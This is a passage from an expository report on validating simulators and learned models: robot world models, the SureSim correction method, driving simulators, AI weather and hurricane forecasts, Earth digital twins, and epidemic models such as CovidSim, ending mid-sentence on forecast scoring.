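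The best of the seven had an average correlation of 0.60 with the reference success rates, and the other six ranged from −0.31 to 0.26. Repeating the reference trials gave a correlation of 0.94, so chance variation doesn't explain the lower figures. They may be partly because three of the five policies were versions of the same one, trained on different amounts of data, and similar policies are harder to rank, though developers often need to compare such versions.

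The models also predicted failures at the wrong steps. In a task of arranging blocks by size, one policy failed while grasping the small block in 66% of the reference trials and while placing it in 16%. In one world model, these figures were 6% and 46%, so a developer who relied on it would work on placing instead of grasping.

Zhang and colleagues then looked for small changes to a scene that sharply reduced a policy's success. In one case, turning a bottle by another 20 degrees cut the reference success rate from 100% to 0%. Four of the seven models predicted that success would rise, one predicted no change, and two predicted a drop of only 20 points. Across 60 such pairs, 95% of the predictions understated the size of the change. Because the team chose pairs with a large drop, there was more room to understate the change than to overstate it, so the 95% figure wouldn't apply to ordinary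 scene changes. Still, it suggests that these models are unreliable near the point where a policy stops working.

A likely reason is that world models are trained on few failures. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) adapted a world model to a real robot arm using only successful demonstrations of moving a cup. They then gave it 71 action sequences that had failed on the real arm. For 65 of them, the model predicted images closer to a success than to the actual failure.

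To correct the model, the team altered successful action sequences, for instance by releasing the cup too early, ran them on the robot, and trained the model on the results. On sequences held out of training, predictions that looked like success fell from 27 of 30 to 10 of 30. The automatic measure behind these counts probably exaggerates the problem, because human raters who reviewed 15 of the failed sequences judged that the model had predicted success in eight before retraining and none after. In a separate simulation test, retraining raised the share of successful runs that the model wrongly expected to fail from 31% to 38%. Retraining on cups also did not clearly improve the model's predictions for cubes.

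Ma and colleagues found that a world model's usefulness for evaluating robot policies depends mainly on whether its generated video keeps following the robot's actions over a long run, and less on how realistic the video looks over a short one. They studied 324,000 video segments, chained into complete episodes of 20 to 30 segments each.

Developers also have no standard correction to apply to every simulator, so they have to measure the error for their own simulator and policy. The Veo simulator's success rates were too low, but both models tested in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) made tasks look easier than they were.

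### Correcting many simulated trials with a few real ones

A small number of paired trials can measure a simulator's average error, and developers can then subtract it from a large number of simulated trials. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, applied it to robots in a method called SureSim. In its simplest form, the estimate of the real success rate is

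μ̂ = (1/N) Σⱼ fⱼ + (1/n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − fᵢ)

The first term is the success rate in N simulated trials, where f is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The second term is the correction, calculated from n further trials that the developers run both in simulation and in reality. In each pair, yᵢ is the real result and fᵢ is the simulated one.

Suppose a policy succeeds in 80% of 1,000 simulated trials. In 50 paired trials, it succeeds 39 times in simulation and 31 times on the real robot. In all eight trials where the results differ, the policy succeeds in simulation and fails on the robot. The correction is (31 − 39)/50 = −0.16, so the estimated real success rate is 80% − 16% = 64%.

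The 50 real trials alone would give 62%, so the main benefit is precision. The differences yᵢ − fᵢ are −1 in 16% of pairs and 0 in the rest, so their variance is 0.16 × 0.84 = 0.134. The real results have a variance of 0.62 × 0.38 = 0.236. The standard error of the corrected estimate is

√(0.134/50 + 0.16/1,000) ≈ 0.053

where 0.16 is the variance of the simulated results, 0.8 × 0.2. The standard error from the 50 real trials alone is √(0.236/50), or about 0.069. Getting it down to 0.053 without a simulator would take about 83 real trials, so the simulator has saved about 33. More simulation adds little after that. Even a million simulated trials would make the estimate only as precise as 88 real ones, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the 50 pairs.

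The saving depends on how often the simulator and the robot agree trial by trial. Suppose the simulator again succeeded in 39 trials and the robot in 31, but they disagreed in 20, with the simulator alone succeeding in 14 and the robot alone in six. The estimate would still be 64%, but it would be only as precise as one from about 31 real trials, so the developers would do better to use their 50 real results alone. Combining simulated and real results helps only when the differences between them vary less than the real results do.

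Badithela and colleagues tested the method on a robot arm that picked up about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. They used 60 paired results at a time. Their calculation was stricter than the one above and guarantees the stated confidence even in small samples. For a policy trained only to put a tomato on a plate, the simulated and real results had a correlation of 0.72, and the method reduced the number of real trials needed by over 25%. For a more general policy, the correlation was 0.59 and the reduction was over 20%.

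When they removed the hardest of the four starting positions from the second test, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and the saving disappeared. The simulator had predicted which position was hard, but not which objects would cause trouble in the other three.

The guarantee also requires the paired trials to be a random sample of the situations the developers care about, and the extra simulated trials to come from the same range of situations. Badithela and colleagues could only approximate this, by taking their extra simulated objects from an online library and removing those unlike any of the real objects.

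Each new policy also needs its own paired trials, because the simulator's error can change with the policy. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank one that reaches new situations or exploits a flaw in the simulator. If an AI system proposes 1,000 policies, developers can use the simulator to choose a few, then run new paired trials on those.

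### Driving simulators

Self-driving companies rely on simulation more than robot laboratories do, because their test failures can kill people. Ars Technica's *Waymo leverages Genie 3 to create a world model for self-driving cars* (2026) reports that Waymo's system has driven more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions in simulation. The company's newest simulator builds on Genie 3, a general world model from Google DeepMind, and generates camera images and readings from lidar, which measures distance with lasers. Waymo (2026) explains that Genie 3 learned from a very large and varied set of videos, which lets engineers explore situations that Waymo's cars have never encountered, such as snow on the Golden Gate Bridge.

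Engineers can use Waymo's simulator to see what would have happened if the car had acted differently, to change the road layout or the behavior of other vehicles, or to change the weather by describing it in words. According to the trade site Martechvibe, Waymo's announcement of the simulator included no benchmark comparisons or independent validation data. Waymo may well have compared the simulator with its own driving records, but outsiders can't tell from the announcement how often a car that stops in time in simulated snow would also do so on a real snowy road.

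Some developers use the learned model for only part of the simulation. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* describes OmniDreams, which generates what the car's sensors would detect inside a simulator called AlpaSim, while other parts of AlpaSim handle traffic and physics. Engineers can then check whether the images are realistic separately from whether the braking distances are right, which is harder when a single model generates everything.

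### Crashes with few real counterparts

Paired trials work well for a robot that fails a third of the time, but they provide little information about events that happen once in thousands of trials. Suppose a car really fails in one of every 10,000 encounters with a cyclist, while the simulator predicts one in 100,000. In 50 paired trials, the chance that neither the real car nor the simulated one fails is above 99%. The correction is then zero, so the developers still have the simulator's figure, which is ten times too low. Fifty pairs without a disagreement can't rule out a disagreement rate of 5%.

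Ordinary driving doesn't supply enough comparisons either. If a type of fatal crash happens once in 100 million miles, 200 million miles will contain two on average. A company that saw two could conclude only that the true rate was probably between 0.1 and 3.6 per 100 million miles, so a simulator that predicted 0.5 and one that predicted 3 would both fit the record.

Engineers can simulate dangerous situations more often than they occur and then weight the results by how often those situations really happen, a method called importance sampling. Suppose a car crashes in 5% of simulated cases where another driver cuts in sharply. If engineers assume that such cut-ins happen on one trip in 10,000, they will estimate five crashes per million trips, but if the real frequency is one trip in 2,000, the estimate should be 25. Badithela and colleagues point out that the real mix of situations is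 hard to model, which can bias such estimates even when each simulated crash is realistic.

The world models in *WorldFailBench* did badly at the point where success turned into failure, so good agreement on ordinary trips isn't enough to show that a simulator can be trusted. Engineers can physically test some parts of a rare crash, such as how far a car slides on snow or whether its cameras detect a dummy in heavy rain, but it is much harder to test how a frightened driver will swerve.

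Simulators are more useful for finding dangerous faults than for showing that none exist. If a simulated car hits a cyclist and engineers reproduce the collision on a track with a dummy, they have found a real fault, even if the simulator is inaccurate in other ways. A million simulated trips through snow without a crash would be much weaker evidence of safety, because the simulator might give the tires too much grip on every trip.

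## The daily record of learned weather models

Serious crashes are too rare to test a driving simulator's predictions about them, but a weather service can check the previous day's forecast every day, at thousands of places. The National Hurricane Center's *Forecast Verification* page offers a file of the errors in individual official Atlantic forecasts since 1970.

Weather forecasts are also easy to score because the decisions they inform don't change the weather. Evacuating a city or closing its airport doesn't alter a hurricane's track, so the track can still be compared with the forecast. An epidemic forecast can turn out wrong because people who heard it stayed at home out of fear, which reduced infections. The weather record tests only part of a decision, because an accurate forecast of the track doesn't show whether evacuating the city was better than telling people to shelter indoors.

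### From past weather to a forecast

A conventional weather model solves equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture. A learned weather model replaces the equations with a neural network that developers train on a reanalysis, which is a reconstruction of past weather that combines old observations with a physics model. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, describe the usual method. The network receives the state of the whole atmosphere, x, at time t and predicts the state a short time later:

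x(t + Δt) = NN(x(t))

The step Δt is often between 6 and 24 hours. Developers adjust the network until its predictions closely match about 40 years of reanalysis, usually the ERA5 dataset. To forecast ten days ahead in six-hour steps, the program runs the network 40 times, using each output as the next input.

A learned weather model makes a forecast in minutes on a single graphics chip, while a physics model needs a supercomputer. But most learned models still rely on physics models to help produce their training data and the starting state for each new forecast, so they can inherit the physics models' errors.

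### Why squared error rewards a blurred forecast

The most common score is the root-mean-square error, or RMSE:

RMSE = √(average of (forecast − observation)²)

Suppose a storm is equally likely to hit a town, bringing winds of 100 km/h, or to miss it, leaving winds of 20 km/h. A forecast of 100 km/h is right half the time and off by 80 the other half, so its RMSE is about 57. A forecast of 60 km/h is always off by 40, so its RMSE is lower, at 40, even though winds of 60 km/h will not occur. A network trained to minimize squared error therefore learns to predict such averages, which smooth out the extremes.

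Forecasters can avoid this problem by issuing an ensemble, a set of forecasts that represents the range of possible outcomes. They score it with the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS:

CRPS = ∫ [F(z) − 1{x ≤ z}]² dz

Here F(z) is the forecast probability that the wind will be at most z. The other term is 0 for z below the observed wind x, and 1 from x upwards. If the wind is equally likely to be 20 or 100 km/h, and half the ensemble predicts each speed, F is 0.5 between those speeds. It is then off by 0.5 across a range of 80 km/h, whichever speed occurs, and the score is 0.5² × 80 = 20. For a single forecast the CRPS is the size of the error, so a forecast of 60 scores 40, and a forecast of 100 scores either 0 or 80, which averages 40. Lower scores are better, so the ensemble that includes both possibilities scores better than either single forecast.

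### The 2025 and 2026 hurricane seasons

The first learned models to rival the best physics models, such as Google DeepMind's GraphCast and Huawei's Pangu-Weather in 2023, issued single forecasts. Google DeepMind's GenCast later issued ensembles. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has run its own learned model, AIFS, operationally alongside its physics model since February 2025. Google's WeatherNext 2 produces ensembles from four networks trained separately to minimize the CRPS.

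After each hurricane season, the US National Hurricane Center scores every forecast, which provides an independent test of learned weather models. In *Forecast Verification Report*, Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026) compared models on identical sets of forecasts. The table gives the average distance between the forecast and actual positions of Atlantic storms in 2025, in nautical miles (1.85 km each). The baseline uses only the storm's recent behavior and the typical behavior of past storms.

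| Forecast | 24 hours | 48 hours | 72 hours | 120 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind ensemble average | 26.4 | 41.4 | 66.5 | 173.1 |
| Official forecast | 31.1 | 49.2 | 81.4 | 168.5 |
| ECMWF physics model | 37.8 | 65.2 | 102.7 | 174.5 |
| US physics model (GFS) | 46.0 | 78.9 | 128.6 | 362.3 |
| Baseline | 88.8 | 191.0 | 293.5 | 428.8 |
| Number of forecasts | 170 | 135 | 103 | 59 |

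At 48 hours, Google's error was 78% below the baseline, compared with 74% for the official forecast. In the eastern Pacific, Google's model was also more accurate than the official forecast from 48 hours onwards, and at five days its error was 87 nautical miles against 112. The samples are small, with only about 11 storms in the Atlantic. The official forecasts were also not purely human, because forecasters began using AI models as guidance that season after testing them with partners, according to the National Weather Service.

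Google's model has done well again in 2026. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports figures from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the Center, for the season up to September 6. Google's track forecasts were more accurate than the official ones across the Atlantic and Pacific. These figures are preliminary. The Center did not publish its official review of the 2025 season until March 2026.

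A hurricane's wind strength is harder to predict than its track. In the Atlantic in 2025, Google's average error at 48 hours was 12.3 knots, compared with 13.1 for the official forecast. In the eastern Pacific, the official forecasts were better than Google's at every lead time. ECMWF's learned model was excellent on tracks but showed basically no skill on wind strength, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026). ECMWF's physics model did no better, with an Atlantic error of 24.3 knots at 48 hours against 22.9 for the baseline, so replacing equations with a network is not the only cause of the failure.

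*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) tested the general weather model behind WeatherNext 2 on storms from 2025. For about 90% of 41 storms, the model gave the storm's actual position a higher probability than ECMWF's physics ensemble did. But its peak winds were too weak at short and medium range, and its ensembles gave inaccurate estimates of uncertainty. The ERA5 data used in training probably contribute to these errors, because they underestimate the strongest winds in cyclones. Google trained its dedicated hurricane system on observed cyclones as well, which may explain why that system forecasts intensity better.

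### Record-breaking weather

A weather model can score well on average and still fail in rare situations. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that Pangu-Weather beat physics models on typhoon tracks overall but did worse on the few storms that turned suddenly.

In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2026, first circulated in 2025), Zhang, Fischer and colleagues compared forecasts of record-breaking weather. They took the most extreme values for each place and calendar month in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017, then found every case in 2018 and 2020 that exceeded them. The year 2020 alone had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, counting each grid point and time separately. ECMWF's high-resolution physics model had smaller errors on these cases than the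 learned models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi at almost all lead times. The learned models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record. Zhang and colleagues concluded that such models have a structural problem with extrapolation.

Two later studies dispute that conclusion. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, point out that the three learned models predict averages, while the physics model produces one possible course of the weather. In the storm example, 60 km/h is the best forecast of the average, yet it is 40 km/h too low every time the storm hits. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, add that selecting more extreme outcomes makes even a perfect forecast of the average look worse. Growing errors therefore don't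 prove that a model cannot extrapolate. But Zhang and colleagues also tested cases in which the forecast itself exceeded the record, and the physics model still did better, which averaging explains less easily.

The older models' forecasts already contained some of the missing information. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) applied the same statistical recalibration to each model's forecasts before scoring them. GraphCast then outperformed the physics model for every variable, type of record and lead time. The recalibration used the same data as the test, so a forecaster could expect a smaller gain on future records.

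Wessel and colleagues compared learned and physics ensembles on heat records set over land in 2022. They used the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability of an event and the outcome (1 if it happened, 0 if it didn't). Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's score was 24% better than that of ECMWF's physics ensemble. Between 39% and 45% of the records, depending on the lead time, were hotter than every forecast in the physics ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2. On July 19, 2022, for example, London was hotter than all 50 physics forecasts made 12 hours earlier, while the learned ensembles gave substantial probability to temperatures near the actual one. After a standard statistical correction, between 9% and 16% of the records were hotter than every physics forecast, but the physics ensemble's Brier score was still worse than WeatherNext 2's.

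Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four learned ensembles on heat, cold and wind. In forecasts two days ahead, the learned ensembles' scores for heat beyond the local record were 18% to 34% better than the physics ensemble's. For heat more than two standard deviations beyond the record, the advantage rose to between 55% and 62%, but that comparison included only 28 cases of such heat, many probably from the same few heatwaves. Results for wind were mixed, and a small version of GenCast did worse than the physics ensemble throughout.

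An ensemble can also improve its score without getting better at predicting the records that occur. About 99% of WeatherNext 2's improvement at the heat-record threshold came from assigning lower probability to records that didn't happen. On the heat records that did happen, its CRPS was 3% worse than the physics ensemble's. A city deciding when to open cooling centers benefits from fewer false alarms, but it would also want to know how many dangerous days the forecast missed.

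### Which data count as the weather

These comparisons need a dataset to represent the actual weather, and the commonly used ones differ on extremes. For 2022, Wessel and colleagues found 622,799 heat records in ERA5 and 795,818 in the starting states of ECMWF's high-resolution forecasts. Only 317,268 records appeared in both. Models tended to do better against the dataset they were trained on.

The choice of standard can even reverse a ranking. When Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the older comparison for 2020, the three learned models forecast temperature records two days ahead better than the physics model when judged against ERA5, but worse when judged against ECMWF's starting states.

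Thermometer readings provide a more independent test, although both datasets use them. Wessel and colleagues compared forecasts with readings from 5,778 weather stations and found that WeatherNext 2's Brier score for records was 10% better than the physics ensemble's at 72 hours and 19% better at 84 hours. About half of the station records were hotter than every forecast in the learned ensembles, compared with 62% to 63% for the physics ensemble. Much of the weakness on record heat is therefore gone in the newer models, but they still miss many local extremes.

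### Removing the strongest storms from training

Weather that sets a record in London may be ordinary in Madrid, so a model can predict it without extrapolating beyond its training data. *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports a stricter test that controlled what the training data contained.

Researchers trained the learned model FourCastNet on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2015. For one version, they removed every sample with a tropical pressure below 988 hectopascals, which roughly corresponds to cyclones of Category 3 or above. This removed a quarter of the data, so they trained another version with a quarter removed at random but all the strong storms kept. Two more versions left out strong storms only in the western Pacific or only in the North Atlantic. They trained five models on each of these four datasets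 and five on the full one, then tested all 25 on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023.

All the versions were about equally accurate on global weather, but the version trained without strong storms could not predict Category 5 cyclones. Its predicted pressures barely fell below 980 hectopascals, while those of the real storms fell below 970. If the forecast started when a storm was already strong, the model weakened it. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, it predicted a moderate Category 3 storm, and nothing in the forecast indicated an error. Removing a quarter of the data at random did not cause this failure, so the missing storms were responsible.

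A model can therefore score well every day and still fail on the first storm stronger than any in its training data. Training on storms from other regions can partly make up for the missing ones. The version trained without strong western Pacific storms still predicted intensification there and matched the fully trained version on 3 of the 13 storms tested.

Sun and colleagues also checked whether the forecast storms obeyed a basic physical relation. Above the lowest layer of air, the inward push of pressure in a cyclone should roughly balance the effects of the wind's circular motion and the Earth's rotation:

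g ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV

Here Z is the height of a surface of constant pressure, r is the distance from the storm's center, V is the wind speed, g is the acceleration due to gravity, and f depends on latitude. This balance held at all distances in ERA5, but in FourCastNet's forecasts it failed within about 200 kilometers of the center, even when the model was trained on the full data.

Newer models do better on a related test. Chalumeau and colleagues found that WeatherNext 2 and an operational version of GenCast reproduced how wind and pressure vary together in ECMWF's data, after allowing for errors in each quantity separately. They did not retrain the models without strong storms, so their results don't show whether the newer models could forecast a storm stronger than any in their training data.

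### Tiny errors and artificial disturbances

In *Can artificial intelligence-based weather prediction models simulate the butterfly effect?* (2023), Tobias Selz and George Craig tested how tiny errors in the starting state grow in Pangu-Weather. In a physics model, such errors grow very quickly, first in small features such as thunderstorms and then in larger weather systems, so making the initial error a thousand times smaller extends the forecast only a little. In Pangu-Weather, they grew slowly, at a rate that didn't depend on their size. Someone relying on the model would wrongly conclude that near-perfect measurements could extend forecasts much further.

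Daily scores don't show this, because errors in today's starting states are large enough to grow at similar rates in both kinds of model. Hassanzadeh and colleagues confirmed the finding and report that newer designs, including GenCast, have the same weakness, which they attribute to training data that leave out small, fast processes. A network can learn how thunderstorms affect larger weather systems on average without reproducing the thunderstorms themselves, so it lacks the errors that would spread from them.

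This omission may also help the forecasts. Hassanzadeh and colleagues compared official versions of Pangu-Weather with different time steps. The version with 24-hour steps stayed skillful for 9.3 days, but its tiny errors grew too slowly. With one-hour steps, error growth was much closer to that of a physics model, but skill lasted only 2.0 days. Some of that loss may come from feeding the output back 24 times as often. In a simple mathematical system where the team fully controlled the data, networks trained on every variable at the shortest step also had realistic error growth, but their forecasts were about seven times worse.

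The team also trained a network to run the weather backwards, and it stayed skillful for 6.5 days into the past. A physics model run backwards fails almost at once, because friction and mixing destroy information about earlier states. A learned model can therefore predict weather well and still differ from the atmosphere in ways that might matter for other questions.

Tests with artificial disturbances have been more encouraging. Gregory Hakim and Sanjit Masanam added isolated disturbances to Pangu-Weather's starting states, such as a patch of steady heating in the tropics, and compared the response with established theory. The model responded realistically, even though, as Sun and colleagues note, these disturbances were very different from any pattern in its training data. The disturbances were not extreme, so the finding is compatible with the failure on Category 5 storms.

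### Questions without a daily score

Suppose a region in drought wants to know whether cloud seeding would bring rain. Seeding releases particles, such as silver iodide, that help cloud water freeze and fall. A typical learned weather model has no input for these particles. A user could imitate seeding by removing some moisture from a simulated cloud, but would have to guess the effect that the model was supposed to predict.

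Adding the particles as an input wouldn't be enough. Crews seed the clouds that look most likely to produce rain, so records of seeding have the hidden-reasons problem described earlier. If the model misjudges how small disturbances grow, it may also misjudge how a change in a few clouds affects the weather nearby. Years of good daily forecasts are little evidence that the model can predict the effects of seeding, because they test it on weather without seeding. A trial that seeded suitable clouds at random would provide much better evidence.

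A changed climate raises a similar difficulty. Sun and colleagues cite work by Rackow and colleagues in which learned models kept relatively robust short-term skill under climate change. But those forecasts start from an atmosphere that is already warmer, so their skill doesn't show that the models can predict how much extra carbon dioxide will warm the planet. A model with no input for carbon dioxide makes the same prediction at any concentration. Hassanzadeh and colleagues note that simplified learned models with missing variables have failed to reproduce the response to outside influences of this kind.

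People already use learned models for what-if questions. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) used one to study Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. They searched for small changes to the starting conditions that would send Fiona into the US East Coast, as Hurricane Sandy did in 2012. The search found a storm with a central pressure more than 20 hectopascals below Sandy's. Emergency planners could use such a scenario, but nobody can compare it with an observed storm. A search for an extreme storm may also find one that results from the model's errors, so planners should run the same starting conditions in a physics model before using the scenario.

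### The dispute over digital twins of the Earth

Several projects plan to answer such questions with a digital twin of the whole planet. The largest European one is Destination Earth, which ECMWF and two European space organizations are building for the European Union. Its first twins cover weather extremes and adaptation to climate change, and are meant to help officials explore the effects of possible policies.

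In *A digital twin of Earth for the green transition* (2021), Peter Bauer, Bjorn Stevens and Wilco Hazeleger argued for building digital twins of Earth that extend the methods behind the great advances in weather forecasting. A finer grid, with points about a kilometer apart, lets a physics model compute large storms directly instead of relying on approximate formulas, which are a leading source of error.

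Saltelli, Melsen and Puy (2025), in *Digital Twins of the Earth Between Vision and Fiction*, object to treating climate policy as a natural next step from weather forecasting. They argue that a digital twin of the Earth combines so many complex models that nobody can thoroughly test how its results depend on its assumptions. They also cite earlier work in hydrology arguing that large models cannot be validated. In a guest post on Roger Pielke Jr.'s blog, Saltelli adds that a finer grid brings in processes that a coarser model could ignore, such as the local climate of a stand of trees, some of which may need descriptions nobody has worked out yet.

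Forecasters can score the weather part of a twin every day, so the claim that large models cannot be validated is too sweeping for that part. The claim is much stronger for the part that predicts the effects of policies. If a government asks how planting a million hectares of forest would change rainfall in 2060, a good record of forecasting next week's rain is little evidence that the twin's answer is right. Running thousands of variations on a fast learned copy of the twin would help to test the twin's assumptions, but only to the extent that the copy responds to changes as the twin does.

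Saltelli and colleagues also worry about power, because rich countries are building the twins, far from many of the people the resulting policies would affect. Sensors record some species and miss others, so conservation money guided by a twin may go to whatever is easiest to measure. Better accuracy would not answer these objections, which are about who chooses the questions and the data.

*Bring digital twins back to Earth*, by Saltelli, Gigerenzer and colleagues, calls for independent institutions to develop a variety of models, including simple ones, rather than a single twin, and to draw on a wider range of data. Officials could also see where the models' answers differ. But models from different institutions can still make the same errors. Zhang and colleagues found that learned models from Google DeepMind, Huawei and the FuXi team tended to go wrong on the same record-breaking events,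 possibly because all three were trained on ERA5.

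## What epidemic models got right and wrong

Epidemiologists, like weather forecasters, can compare last month's forecasts with what happened. But in an epidemic, governments also want to know what a measure such as closing schools would achieve.

### A compartment model

A compartment model divides a population into groups and calculates how quickly people move between them. In the widely used SEIR model, S people are susceptible, E are infected but can't yet infect others, I are infectious, and R have recovered and are immune. In a population of N people,

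dS/dt = −βSI/N

dE/dt = βSI/N − σE

dI/dt = σE − γI

dR/dt = γI

Here β is the number of people an infectious person would infect each day if everyone else were susceptible. On average, people spend 1/σ days in the E group and 1/γ days in the I group. An early case therefore infects β/γ others, a number epidemiologists call R₀. An outbreak grows if R₀ is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1.

Suppose a new flu-like virus has a latent period (1/σ) of 2 days, an infectious period (1/γ) of 3 days and a transmission rate (β) of 0.5 per day, so that R₀ is 1.5. If there are 100 new cases in one week, the model predicts 188, 354 and 665 in the next three. β can be divided into transmission in schools and transmission everywhere else. Schools contribute 0.1 and other places 0.4 in setting A, while schools contribute 0.2 and other places 0.3 in setting B. Both add up to 0.5, so the model predicts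 the same number of cases in both settings as long as schools stay open.

Closing schools has different effects in settings A and B. If closure stops all transmission in schools and adds none elsewhere, each early case infects 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 others in A and 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 in B. After a short adjustment, cases still grow by almost a third every week in A but fall by about 13% a week in B. If schools stayed closed, 31% of people in A would eventually catch the virus, compared with 58% if schools stayed open. In B the outbreak would die out, but it could start again once schools reopened, because almost everyone would still be susceptible.

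More case counts from the same period would not help choose between A and B. Counts from a school holiday might, although families also travel more then. The two durations are also uncertain. If both were twice as long, the same case counts would imply an R₀ of about 2.1, and even the larger cut in transmission would only reduce it to about 1.3.

Koenen, Balvert and colleagues (2021), in *Forecasting the spread of SARS-CoV-2 is inherently ambiguous*, found a similar problem using real assumptions about COVID-19. Several versions of their model gave realistic numbers of deaths and intensive-care admissions but very different numbers of infected and immune people. *Modelling Covid-19 under uncertainty*, written in the first year of the pandemic, conceded there was no model for predicting the impact of masks, home working or school closures.

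### Forecasts, scenarios and feedback

A forecast predicts what will happen, including how governments and the public will respond. A scenario projection describes what would happen under stated conditions, such as schools closing in March and 70% of adults getting vaccinated. *Infectious disease modeling for public health practice*, a guide for US health departments, recommends distinguishing the two. Anyone can score a forecast once the outcome is known, but they can score a scenario projection only if its conditions come about, at least approximately.

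Sometimes a projection changes the behavior it assumes. Suppose a model projects 10,000 deaths in a city if nobody changes their behavior. The news alarms people, they stay at home, and 2,000 die. If they had not changed their behavior, 10,000 may have died, or only 4,000, but nobody will ever observe the true figure. This is the problem of missing outcomes described earlier, except that here the projection also helped determine which outcome would be missing.

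In *Inherently high uncertainty in predicting the time evolution of epidemics*, Park, Kim and Lee (2021) found that adding a small behavioral response to a compartment model could delay the epidemic's peak by up to 50%. Modelers can afterwards rerun a projection with the measures that a government actually took. This is a useful check, but they already know the outcome by then and may adjust uncertain assumptions about behavior until the model fits.

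### CovidSim and Report 9

The best-known projection of the pandemic came from CovidSim, a simulator developed at Imperial College London. CovidSim follows individual simulated people through households, schools, workplaces and the wider community, instead of counting people in compartments. Neil Ferguson and colleagues had written it to study pandemic flu. On March 16, 2020, they published *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand*, usually called Report 9, which used the simulator to compare policies for Great Britain and the United States.

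Report 9 projected about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States with an R₀ of 2.4, no control measures and no change in behavior, a scenario the team called unlikely. The team also simulated a policy of isolating cases, quarantining their households and keeping people over 70 away from others. In the simulations, this policy roughly halved deaths, but patients still needed about eight times as many intensive-care beds as Britain had.

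The team therefore recommended stricter measures, including social distancing for the whole population. In one set of runs, they combined distancing, case isolation, household quarantine and school closures, switching the distancing and closures on when intensive care began to fill and off when it emptied. Projected deaths over two years ranged from 5,600 to 48,000, depending on R₀ and on how full intensive care had to be before distancing and closures started.

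The British government, which relied partly on CovidSim, announced school closures two days later and a national lockdown on March 23. The projection of 510,000 deaths assumed that the country did nothing, so the lower actual toll doesn't make it a failed forecast, as people have since called it. The lower projections are almost as hard to check against what happened. Well over 150,000 people in the United Kingdom died of COVID-19 in the first two years, far more than 48,000, but the real measures started and stopped at different times from the simulated ones.

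Much of the public criticism concerned the code. Ferguson acknowledged that it consisted of thousands of undocumented lines, written at least 13 years earlier. That spring, the team released a version that engineers from Microsoft and elsewhere had helped clean up. Programmers complained about its structure and lack of tests. They also found that two runs could give different results with the same random seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices to make a run exactly repeatable. Some critics wanted governments to disregard everything the simulator had produced.

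The developers answered that they averaged over many runs, so small differences between runs didn't matter. That answer is reasonable if the fault only reshuffles the random choices. But the fault still makes other bugs harder to find, because a programmer who changes a line and gets a new result can't tell whether the change or the fault caused the difference.

Stephen Eglen, a computational neuroscientist at the University of Cambridge, then ran the code independently. In June 2020 he reported that he had reproduced the main results of Report 9, with small differences. This was good evidence that the published numbers came from the program. It could not show that the program's assumptions were right, because a wrong assumption would have affected both runs in the same way.

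In *Effect of school closures on mortality from coronavirus disease 2019* (2020), Rice, Wynne and colleagues at the University of Edinburgh also reproduced the results and compared the simulator with later data. They found that CovidSim would have forecast the first wave well with an R₀ of about 3.5, which is higher than the 2.0 to 2.6 considered in Report 9. So the simulator may have been adequate for the first wave, but its users had set R₀ too low.

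In some of the Edinburgh runs, adding school closures to other temporary measures increased the total number of deaths. The closures protected young people, who were at little risk, and left more of them susceptible when the measures ended. The next wave was larger and reached more old people. This result depends on when the measures end and on the assumption that no vaccine arrives in time. A government considering school closures therefore has a reason to ask how long they would last and what would follow them.

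*The impact of uncertainty on predictions of the CovidSim epidemiological code* (Edeling and colleagues, 2021) found that the simulator could magnify uncertainty in its inputs by up to 300%. The team studied the 19 of CovidSim's 940 parameters that affected the output most. Up to two thirds of the variation in the results came from three of them: the time before an infected person becomes infectious, the delay before people with the disease isolate, and the effectiveness of social distancing. Scientists could measure the first more precisely by studying patients, but the other two depend on how the public behaves under new rules.

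Eglen reran the simulator with the same inputs and got nearly the same projections. When Edeling and colleagues varied the inputs within plausible limits, the projections changed greatly. A minister who heard only about Eglen's result might have thought the projections much more certain than they were. The projections also differed systematically from the recorded deaths, so uncertainty about the simulator's parameters was not the only problem.

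### The record of short-term forecasts

In April 2020, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and a university laboratory set up the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected forecasts from many teams every week before anyone knew the outcome. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) assesses how well 28 of the Hub's models forecast reported deaths one to four weeks ahead, over 79 weeks.

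They used the weighted interval score, or WIS, which resembles the CRPS used for weather. A team submits several intervals, such as a range that should contain the outcome 95% of the time. An interval from l to u that should miss a share α of outcomes gets the score

(u − l) + (2/α) × (distance of the outcome outside the interval)

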